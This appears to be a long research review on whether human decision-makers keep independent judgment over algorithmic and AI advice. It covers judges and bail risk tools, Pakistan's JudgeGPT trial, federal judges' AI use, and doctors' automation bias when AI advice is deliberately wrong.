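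One objection is that the judges may have been pursuing something other than a low misconduct rate. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the misconduct rate is a fairer standard here than it would be for sentencing, where judges legitimately weigh several aims. Judges might still worry more about a violent crime than a missed hearing. Angelova and colleagues therefore weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges did worse on that measure. They also split the cases by the defendant's race, age and education and by the severity of the charge, and at least 74 per cent of judges did worse in every subgroup.

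The study counts arrests, not crimes, and these checks don't correct for that. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, an algorithm built to predict arrests will look accurate partly because it predicts where the police will be. A judge who deliberately discounted such arrests would score lower as a result.

Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main results. The study covers one city, so judges elsewhere may do better or worse.

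### What the better judges did differently

Results for individual judges are noisy, so to study what the better ones did, the researchers looked beyond the top 10 per cent and included every judge with more than about a one-in-ten chance of outperforming the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the defendants these judges released was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm, compared with 3.5 points higher for the other judges. Luck doesn't explain all of this, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

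Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that estimate is imprecise because there were only 62 judges.

The better and weaker judges treated the facts behind the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although both of these did predict misconduct.

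Twenty-eight of the judges also rated how much various factors mattered when they set money bail. The better judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to race. In their actual decisions, the better judges were about 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, 13 points more likely to order supervision, and about 10 points less likely to use money bail.

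Angelova and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups mainly to how well they predict who will misbehave. Some of it could instead come from the conditions of release. A defendant who gets drug treatment may come to court because of the treatment, in which case the judge has reduced the risk and not just estimated it well. This might help explain why the information the researchers coded from the written reports accounts for almost none of the better judges' advantage, even though judges in this city generally decide from those reports before they speak to the defendant.

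Unrelated cases also affected the weaker judges' decisions. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed, although the difference between the two groups falls just short of statistical significance. Angelova and colleagues attribute the drop to a vivid recent case coming too easily to mind, but fear of being the next judge in the news would produce the same pattern.

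### What happens when judges follow the advice more often

If most overrides make decisions worse, judges who override less should get better results. A study for the research organisation RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release. Fifteen per cent of judges followed them less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who followed the advice at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate, but the recidivism rate of the defendants assigned to them was no different. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the advice more.

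Anwar and colleagues conclude that the less compliant judges could release more people without making the public less safe. This could be true for either of two reasons. The additional people may have been low risk, as the tool indicated. Or some of them may have offended while awaiting trial, but jailing them would have led to as many offences later, since people can lose their jobs and homes when they are detained. Either reason would support releasing them, but only the first would show that the tool's risk assessments were correct.

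Judges who comply more are not necessarily better at assessing risk. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how well the judge performed at a given release rate. Following release recommendations more often mostly makes a judge more lenient, and the RAND study suggests that this leniency did little harm.

Anwar and colleagues found that judges often departed from the advice because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. New York City's judges seem to do something similar. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) draws on 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The Collaborative's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that judges were more likely to follow a recommendation of unconditional release when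 the defendant had no earlier warrants, although the assessment already takes criminal history into account. Green and Chen saw the same double counting among laypeople. When the assessment recommended unconditional release in violent felony cases, judges followed the recommendation for 26 per cent of Black defendants, 32 per cent of Hispanic defendants and 43 per cent of white defendants. The researchers linked the gap to judges giving too much weight to factors that are correlated with race.

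Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) notes that the researchers didn't watch the hearings or ask the judges for their reasons. Some of those judges may have known something about the case that justified bail. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) likewise found that judges in a large county in the south-eastern United States frequently replaced the tool's recommendation with something more punitive, often involving money, and that the tool did little to shorten detention.

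### A tool that judges had no use for

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials across Pennsylvania, where courts were supposed to start consulting a risk tool at sentencing in 2020. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some didn't know it existed or where its recommendations would appear.

The judges' main reason for departing from the tool's recommendations was that it didn't help them. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk scores from what judges see. The tool now only suggests ordering more information, usually a background report, for defendants it rates as low or high risk. In some counties the report contains little that a judge can't learn by asking the defendant, and in others it already includes a different risk assessment. Getting a report can take 60 days, which a low-risk defendant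 might spend in jail.

Many judges also worried about racial bias, or thought an experienced judge would do better than the tool. One said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But Pruss considers these reasons secondary, because even judges who liked risk assessment dismissed this tool, and most of the judges interviewed wanted more data. Over half would have preferred to know, for instance, which programmes work best in drug cases.

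Pruss developed the interview questions with a campaign group, the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, and favours abolishing such tools. That could have shaped the answers, although the commission's early analysis also found that the tool had no effect. Because the tool gave judges hardly any advice, their behaviour shows little about whether they can resist a machine's advice.

### Scores as a justification

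Judges can also use a score without letting it change their minds. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges, 44 per cent of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. The courts were in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. Esthappan also observed 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

The judges cited scores selectively. Many opened their hearings by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score didn't support their decision, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason of their own. One judge admitted to sometimes using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do", such as releasing someone the victim wanted kept in jail.

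Esthappan argues that citing scores selectively mainly helps judges justify harsh decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges cite scores selectively than that they do it mainly to justify harshness, since one judge interviewed used the score to defend leniency. That fits Albright's argument that a recommendation can reduce the blame a judge faces for a release. Esthappan didn't measure outcomes, so it is unknown which use is more common.

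Other departures in the same courts look more like attempts to correct for facts that the tool arguably weighted badly or left out. One judge described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose high score came from a long criminal history. She routinely disregarded scores like that. She also worried that the tool didn't account for weapons, and Esthappan later watched her detain a low-scoring defendant who had allegedly used a high-capacity magazine. Interviews can't show whether these reasons made her decisions more accurate.

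Time pressure can instead lead judges to rely on the score. One judge said he normally looked for the reasons behind a high score, but when he was in a hurry, he opened the file and went straight to the number. The same judge can therefore check one score carefully and accept another without reading anything else.

### Officers who change the advice first

A pretrial officer may alter a recommendation before the judge sees it. These officers interview defendants, fill in the risk assessment and write the report for the court. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system: 26 supervisors or data analysts in 11 states, and 48 people in Virginia, mostly pretrial officers and supervisors.

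To complete Virginia's assessment, officers must answer whether the defendant has a job and a history of drug abuse, and they have room to interpret both questions. In one agency, an officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, while a colleague required 30 and excluded odd jobs. Another officer described changing these answers when a defendant was close to the cut-off, to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new answers if they seemed legitimate.

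Officers can also override the recommendation openly by giving the court a written reason. State guidelines limit these overrides to 15 per cent of recommendations, but an officer can avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding comments about aggravating or mitigating circumstances.

Some pretrial officers recommended jail for people addicted to drugs because they feared an overdose, a danger the tool doesn't measure. Others were protecting themselves. One officer routinely opposed bail in rape cases, whatever the tool recommended, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency for a later crime, and wanted the judge to overrule that advice if anyone did. If the judge also follows the officer's recommendation to avoid blame, the defendant can stay in jail even though nobody has decided that the risk requires it.

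These changes also distort the agreement rate. Suppose an officer changes the inputs in 10 of 100 cases, reversing the recommendation each time, and the judge follows all 100 recommendations. The records would show complete agreement with the tool, although the judge unknowingly departed from its original recommendation ten times. Formal overrides are easier to trace. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention, and the judge could see both recommendations.

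### Which departures are independent judgment?

A court's data can be identical for judges who use recommendations in different ways. Suppose three judges each receive 100 recommendations to release, and their decisions match 70 of them. The first judge never looks at the recommendations. The second decides first and then cites the recommendation in the 70 cases where it supports that decision. The third reads every recommendation and departs from 30 because of facts the tool lacks.

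| What the judge does | How the data record it | Does the judge check the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | Agreement or departure, depending on whether the two happen to match | No |
| Decides first and cites the advice when it fits | Agreement or departure, in the same way | No |
| Follows the advice without reading the file | Agreement | No |
| Compares the advice with relevant facts, then follows or corrects it | Agreement or departure | Yes |

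Human oversight of an algorithm is supposed to provide a reviewer who considers the tool's advice but still judges independently. A judge who ignores the tool is independent of it, but can't catch its mistakes or benefit when it is right. Selective citation, in which a judge cites the advice only when it supports the decision, resembles selective adherence, in which a judge follows the advice only when it fits their existing beliefs. With selective citation, however, the advice may have had no effect on the decision.

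Checking the advice isn't enough either, because a judge can correct it for bad reasons. A judge who detains someone for having no telephone number may believe that the algorithm has overlooked a warning sign. Angelova and colleagues could identify such corrections as mistakes only because they had estimated what the people in jail would have done if released. A court that monitored override rates could not have told the better judges in their study from the weaker ones, since both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

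## What do judges ask of generative AI, and does it steer them?

Judges who have a chatbot mostly ask it to explain the law or improve their writing. But in a large experiment in Pakistan, judges used about a fifth of their requests to delegate some of the substance of a case, such as deciding who should win. Training greatly increased judges' use of the chatbot, but the experiment didn't test whether their rulings followed its answers.

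### A chatbot built for trial judges

For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a question, the system searches about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes by keyword. It adds the ten best-matching passages to the question, and the model writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to check the source.

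The 1,559 participants were volunteers and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Comparison | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Both courses had six evening lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with the chatbot, and learned to check its answers against the sources.

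The comparison group had no access to JudgeGPT but could use other chatbots. In a follow-up survey, 55 per cent of this group said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The experiment therefore measures what JudgeGPT and its training added to AI use that was already common.

### Training made judges use it more

Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts on average, compared with about 10 logins and 25 prompts for those with general training. The estimates imply that roughly 78 per cent of judges with targeted training and 62 per cent of those with general training logged in at least once, so the groups differed more in how much they used the chatbot than in whether they tried it.

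Part of the gap arose for reasons other than judges finding the tool useful. The targeted course set homework that required AI, and the organisers promised a trip to a symposium in Zurich to the most engaged 1 per cent of participants in all the courses. Most judges with targeted training also got access in 2024, whereas the general-training group started in February 2025 and had less time to log in. But over each group's first 40 weeks, judges with targeted training still logged in about three times as often as the general-training group and sent more than four times as many prompts.

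Judges' support for using generative AI in their work rose by about 0.22 points on a four-point scale in both groups with access to the chatbot, although the group with general training used it much less often than the other.

Use also fell, from 692 of 1,326 registered accounts active in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 in May 2026. Users of those 234 accounts logged in about five times each that month. As with the Scottish log-ins, the figures don't show why. Some judges may have lost interest or switched to newer chatbots.

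### Questions about the law, and questions about the case

Mehmood and colleagues had a language model sort judges' conversations with JudgeGPT by task. The sorting used the judges' prompts but not the chatbot's answers.

| What the judge asked for | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| An answer to a general legal question | 40% |
| Improvements to text the judge had written | 17% |
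| New text, such as a draft order | 15% |
| Statutes or past cases on a point | 12% |
| What to decide in a specific case | 8% |
| A summary of a document, or answers about it | 4% |
| Anything else, including translation and personal use | 5% |

A second classification sorted the prompts by how much of the thinking the judge had left to the chatbot. In nearly 60 per cent, the judge only asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted the chatbot to write, edit or format the text.

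Another fifth were what Mehmood and colleagues call substantive delegation, in which the judge gave the chatbot little beyond the facts and asked it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business that one of them said their late father had owned, and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Delegation made up 18 per cent of the average judge's conversations but only 12.5 per cent of the median judge's, so some judges delegated far more than others.

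Judges could be delegating less or more than a fifth of the time. A judge who asks who should win may already have a view and want to test it, which is closer to the Scottish idea of checking a sentence against past cases. But the answer to a question that seems general can also decide a case. If a judge asks for the deadline for an application and the chatbot gives the wrong one, the judge may reject a valid application without having asked for advice on it.

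Compared with general training, targeted training increased the share of judges' requests for improving and summarising text and reduced the share of general legal questions. The course had warned that such questions are especially likely to produce invented answers. Training also led judges to make more requests in which they had already decided the substance. Mehmood and colleagues interpret this as judges keeping control of the decision, but they don't say that delegation fell.

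Even if delegation did fall as a share of prompts, judges who received targeted training may have delegated more often in total because they used the chatbot so much more. Suppose delegation made up 25 per cent of prompts after general training and 15 per cent after targeted training. At the measured rates of use, judges would have averaged about 6 delegating prompts each in the first group and 32 in the second.

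### More cases resolved, on weaker evidence

The findings about use and written judgments are based on random assignment, while those about cases resolved and appeals are based on comparisons between districts. The district comparisons have only one year of data after the first judges got access.

| Outcome | Result for targeted training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgment text classed as AI-written | 8.5 points higher, from 15% | 191 randomly assigned judges |
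| Later judgment rated better than an earlier one by the same judge | 59% of comparisons, against 42% | 259 randomly assigned judges |
| Biased language about women or in favour of Islam | No detectable change | 487 randomly assigned judges |
| Cases resolved | 6.3% higher where a fifth of judges had the training | 118 districts, one later year |
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases | Less than 1% lower where a fifth of judges had the training | The same districts |

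The main result is the increase in cases resolved, equal to 1,848 a year in a district with the median share of trained judges. Court records give case totals by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues couldn't directly compare the randomly assigned groups. They calculated the share of each district's judges who had started targeted training in March 2024, and tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases that year.

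That share isn't fully random, because it depends on how many of a district's judges volunteered. A district with many volunteers may have had energetic leadership or been about to speed up for some other reason. But districts with larger and smaller shares looked similar beforehand, which makes these explanations less likely.

The outcome also fluctuated widely. Across all the districts, the number of cases resolved fell by about half in 2022, then rose by 83 per cent in 2023 and another 50 per cent in 2024. The method removes changes that affect every district equally. But if the 2024 surge happened to be larger in districts with more trained judges, the difference would look like an effect of the chatbot.

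The estimate is also hard to reconcile with how little judges used the tool. By the researchers' calculation, it implies that a trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. Between March and August 2024, when only the first group of judges had access, registered accounts averaged about ten logged conversations a month, so each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra resolved cases. The true effect is probably smaller, although a judge can reuse one good template many times or apply the course's lessons with another chatbot.

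The summary statistics also report an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, although a share can't exceed 1. The table may show the wrong variable, but the estimates for cases and appeals both depend on this share, so the discrepancy needs an explanation.

Appeals are a limited check on quality. The estimated fall isn't statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes, and it covers only appeals within the district courts. Reversals by the High Courts may take years to appear.

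### What happened to the judgments

Pakistan's lower courts don't systematically digitise their judgments, so the researchers analysed those that judges submitted through the course. Judges may have chosen their better work, and each analysis covers only a minority of participants.

Detection software classed 15 per cent of the text in the comparison group's judgments as AI-written. Targeted training raised that share by an estimated 8.5 percentage points and general training by an estimated 28, but the second estimate is very imprecise. A joint test that is more reliable in small samples can't rule out that neither type of training had an effect (p = 0.16).

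To measure quality, a language model compared pairs of judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the course. A model may rate prose more highly when another model has polished it, so two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the same pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent. The model's ratings therefore seem about as reliable as one lawyer's, although chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. The improvement after targeted training is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 34 percentage points.

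Judgments might also have become less thorough. After targeted training, they contained an estimated 2.9 fewer references to statutes and precedents each, where the comparison group averaged 7.4 references per judgment. The margin of error is about 6 in either direction, so the true change could be anything from a large drop to a moderate increase.

The scores for biased language ran from 0 to 3, and the estimated changes were close to zero. The scores measure how a judgment discusses women or Islam, and a chatbot could change who wins a case without changing that language.

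### Whether rulings followed the answers

None of these outcomes measures whether JudgeGPT steers judges. If its answers tended to favour bail and judges followed them, more defendants would be released, but the judgments could be just as readable and attract no more appeals. Mehmood and colleagues don't report whether judges with access granted bail more often, or whether individual rulings matched the chatbot's answers.

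The chat histories could help fill part of this gap. Where a judge asked the AI what to decide, researchers could compare its answer with the eventual ruling. This would show how often the two agreed, but not whether the AI influenced the ruling.

An experiment with mock case files could directly measure how much AI drafts influence judges' decisions. Some judges would receive an AI draft that grants bail, others an equally well-argued draft that refuses it, and a third group no draft. Putting a misquoted statute in some drafts would also show how many judges check the sources.

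It is unclear whether the results carry over to models newer than the GPT-4 family. A more accurate model gives judges better reason to follow its answers, but it may also make them less careful about the errors that remain. Better drafting could also lead judges to ask less for polishing and more for whole judgments. JudgeGPT's use had fallen by 2026, so its later logs provide little evidence on any of this.

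### What American federal judges report

The best comparable US figures are self-reported. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of federal judges about how they and their staff use AI. The researchers emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the courts they covered, and 112 replied.

About 60 per cent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 38 per cent never had. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 17 per cent used AI weekly and 5 per cent daily. The most popular tool was the AI research service in Westlaw, a legal database, followed by ChatGPT.

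With 112 replies, the margin of error on the 60 per cent is about 9 percentage points, but the 390 judges who didn't reply create more uncertainty. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if none of them had used AI, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. Judges interested in AI were probably more willing to answer, which would make the 60 per cent too high. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate, and their work differs from that of a judge who sentences defendants.

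Legal research was the main use for 30 per cent and document review for about 16 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent named informing or making decisions. The American figure covers only what judges use AI for most often, so it isn't directly comparable with the fifth of prompts in Pakistan, which is much higher. A judge who delegates one request in five and does research with the rest would be recorded in the survey as using AI mainly for research. Judges may also be reluctant to say in a survey that AI helps them decide, whereas the Pakistani figure comes from what judges typed.

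AI training is less common than AI use. Forty-five per cent of the American judges said court administrators hadn't provided any training, and another 16 per cent weren't sure. Three-quarters of those who were offered training attended. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that three judges have set up a Judicial AI Consortium to fill the gap. If American judges respond to training as Pakistani judges did, more of it will make them use AI more often and more carefully.

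### Drafts as advice

A draft is harder to set aside than a score, because a judge who disagrees with it has to write a replacement. In Kentucky, by contrast, a judge could depart from a bail recommendation with two words. If writing an order takes an hour and checking a draft takes 15 minutes, a judge who accepts the draft saves 45 minutes, while one who rejects it and starts again spends an hour and a quarter. A judge deciding 115 cases a month therefore has a strong practical reason to accept a tolerable draft, although asking the chatbot to argue the other way would make disagreeing less work.

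In 2025 two judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that were issued with errors, according to PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes a mishap involving federal judge Neals and the argument that followed over whether interns should be allowed to use AI. In such cases, the judge may not know that AI produced the text. A ban in chambers doesn't guarantee that the judge will know, and only 20 per cent of judges in the federal survey had one.

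These cases show that a judge's signature doesn't guarantee that someone checked the text. They can't show how often errors get through, because we know only of the cases where someone noticed the mistakes. An error in the text also doesn't mean that AI changed the result, since the judge might have ruled the same way with correct citations.

In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, describes testing AI drafting on one of his own cases. The trial concerned a state election law and produced more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. He ran the test only after publishing his findings, so the draft couldn't influence them. He warned that a judge could become anchored to an AI's response, or accept it because it matched what the judge already believed.

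Rodriguez asked for draft findings and conclusions on one free-speech claim from a document-review system that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only two or three of the 12 pages were relevant. The draft also discussed other parts of the law and parties who had left the case. Faults this obvious offer some protection against a judge signing the draft unread.

The two sides disagreed about how strictly the court should review the law, and the draft applied the same strict standard that Rodriguez had. He suspects it did so only because the plaintiffs, who wanted that standard, had filed more briefs. A judge who saw the draft before ruling might have mistaken the match for independent support for the strict standard.

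To get a more relevant draft, Rodriguez narrowed his request to the facts, named the parties and listed the points to cover. He acknowledges that this built some of his own judgments and assumptions into the prompt. A judge who does this before ruling could get those assumptions back as fluent findings and become more confident in them. Because the judge shapes the draft and the draft may shape the ruling, comparing the two wouldn't show which had influenced the other.

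In that article, Rodriguez wrote that he didn't use generative AI to draft orders he would file, and wouldn't for the time being. By April 2026 he was using it to draft rulings, according to the news article *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026).

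## Do doctors and public officials follow advice that is wrong?

Doctors often follow wrong advice when researchers plant it in a diagnostic task, but they dismiss many of the prescription warnings they get from hospital software. There is less evidence on officials, and it is more mixed. Child-welfare screeners followed a risk score less often when it was miscalculated, but bank and personnel staff followed discriminatory recommendations as often as fair ones.

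A biopsy or a later scan can often show whether a patient had a disease, so researchers can give doctors advice they know is false and count how often it ends up in the doctors' diagnoses. Researchers mostly can't run this kind of test in courts.

### Planted errors in medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

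| Reader's experience | Graded correctly after a correct suggestion | Graded correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers' experience made little difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time.

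The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers doesn't isolate the harm done by wrong advice, because nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion. For example, if these readers would have been right 60 per cent of the time on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, the harm was even smaller.

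*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the AI system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals, and it is hard to say whether they would be higher or lower there. Readers would see fewer errors from a more accurate product, but they might miss a larger share of them, since people seem to become less watchful when a system is consistently accurate.

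*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI markings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marking, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group probably had about three people, so the last result is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by false markings.

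Wrong advice can also make a doctor look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent on images where the AI missed a cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at these images. Missed cancers are harder to catch than false alarms because the doctor has to search the whole image instead of checking a spot the AI has marked.

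### When a language model gives the wrong diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

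Doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for doctors given unmodified ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases with flawed recommendations and 90.5 per cent with unmodified ones.

The 14-point difference probably understates how much each planted error lowered scores. If the score averages all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three with identical advice, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups did so. If the same share consulted it on the cases with flawed advice, the loss among those who did would be about 40 points.

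A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice to 72 doctors and found that cues about its accuracy raised their scores by 7.6 points. Doctors with and without the cues all had the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, and its published summary doesn't divide the results by experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

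A model's own mistakes may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses during it. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant generated suggestions in all 260 consultations, but the doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random. Comparing the hidden suggestions with the doctors' own diagnoses shows how often doctors reach the assistant's answer without seeing it.

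| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when hidden | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40.4% (19 of 47) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Correct | 64.4% (47 of 73) | 82.0% (73 of 89) |

The second row assumes that the suggestion was correct in every consultation that Cusacovich and colleagues didn't class as having a wrong one.

Doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant in 57 per cent of cases, but judging by the hidden suggestions, most of those matches would probably have occurred without it. Some of the shared mistakes may have a common cause, because the assistant's only input was the conversation that the doctor was steering. If the doctor never asked about travel, for example, both lacked that information.

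Showing doctors a suggestion increased how often they matched it by about 16 points when it was wrong and 18 when it was correct. The doctors therefore seem to have moved towards the assistant's suggestions about equally whether they were right or wrong. The numbers are too small to be sure of this, and even the increase for wrong suggestions isn't statistically significant (adjusted estimate 17.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

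The assistant still helped overall, because its suggestions were correct more often than not. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of consultations in which at least one was correct rose from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy rose by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest. The doctors couldn't use reference works with or without the assistant, which favours the assistant. One of the three authors works for the company that makes it.

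How a model presents its advice may also affect whether doctors follow it when it is wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group received a single diagnosis from GPT-4, another a ranked list of five, a third a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and a fourth no help. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw either of the other formats.

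Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes doctors less likely to think of anything that isn't on it. But the model made different mistakes in each format (seven wrong leading diagnoses with the list, four with the reasoning), so the mistakes in the list may have been more tempting. These percentages also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the model.

### What experience protects against

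In the imaging studies, experienced readers resisted wrong advice better, but Spitzer and colleagues found that the effects of the three formats were largely consistent across levels of experience. For rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that misleading answers greatly reduced the benefit.

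Experience can also make doctors reject advice more often without making them much better at choosing which advice to reject. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI's answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. In these, professors switched to its answer 66 per cent of the time, senior residents 84 per cent and junior residents 80 per cent. When they rejected the advice, professors' final diagnoses were correct in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents' in 14 of 30 and junior residents' in 8 of 48 (inferred from the totals).

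These counts allow a rough estimate of the two measures of reliance introduced at the start. Clinicians who began wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer at least 84 per cent of the time. Those who began right when it was wrong kept their answer about 70 per cent of the time. So they distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, but they also gave up some correct diagnoses. They had named a disease from each image before seeing the AI's answer, which may have helped. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians appear to defer more when the advice comes first.

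### Radiologists who discount good predictions

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and learn too little from correct advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists received AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as statistically independent of what they already know.

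The second mistake is easy to make, because agreement between two sources feels like confirmation. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, and the AI's prediction multiplies them by 6. If the two were independent, the combined odds would be

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 6 = \frac{24}{9}$$

which is a probability of 73 per cent. But the AI may have reacted to the same shadow. If its prediction already includes everything the radiologist saw, the radiologist's own reading adds nothing, and the correct odds are 6/9, or 40 per cent.

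Now suppose the radiologist's reading is reassuring and divides the odds by 4. With complete overlap, the correct probability is still 40 per cent. The table adds a radiologist who also underweights the AI's prediction, counting it as a factor of 3 instead of 6.

| Radiologist's own reading | Correct probability | If treated as independent | If also underweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 40% | 73% | 57% |
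| Reassuring | 40% | 14% | 8% |

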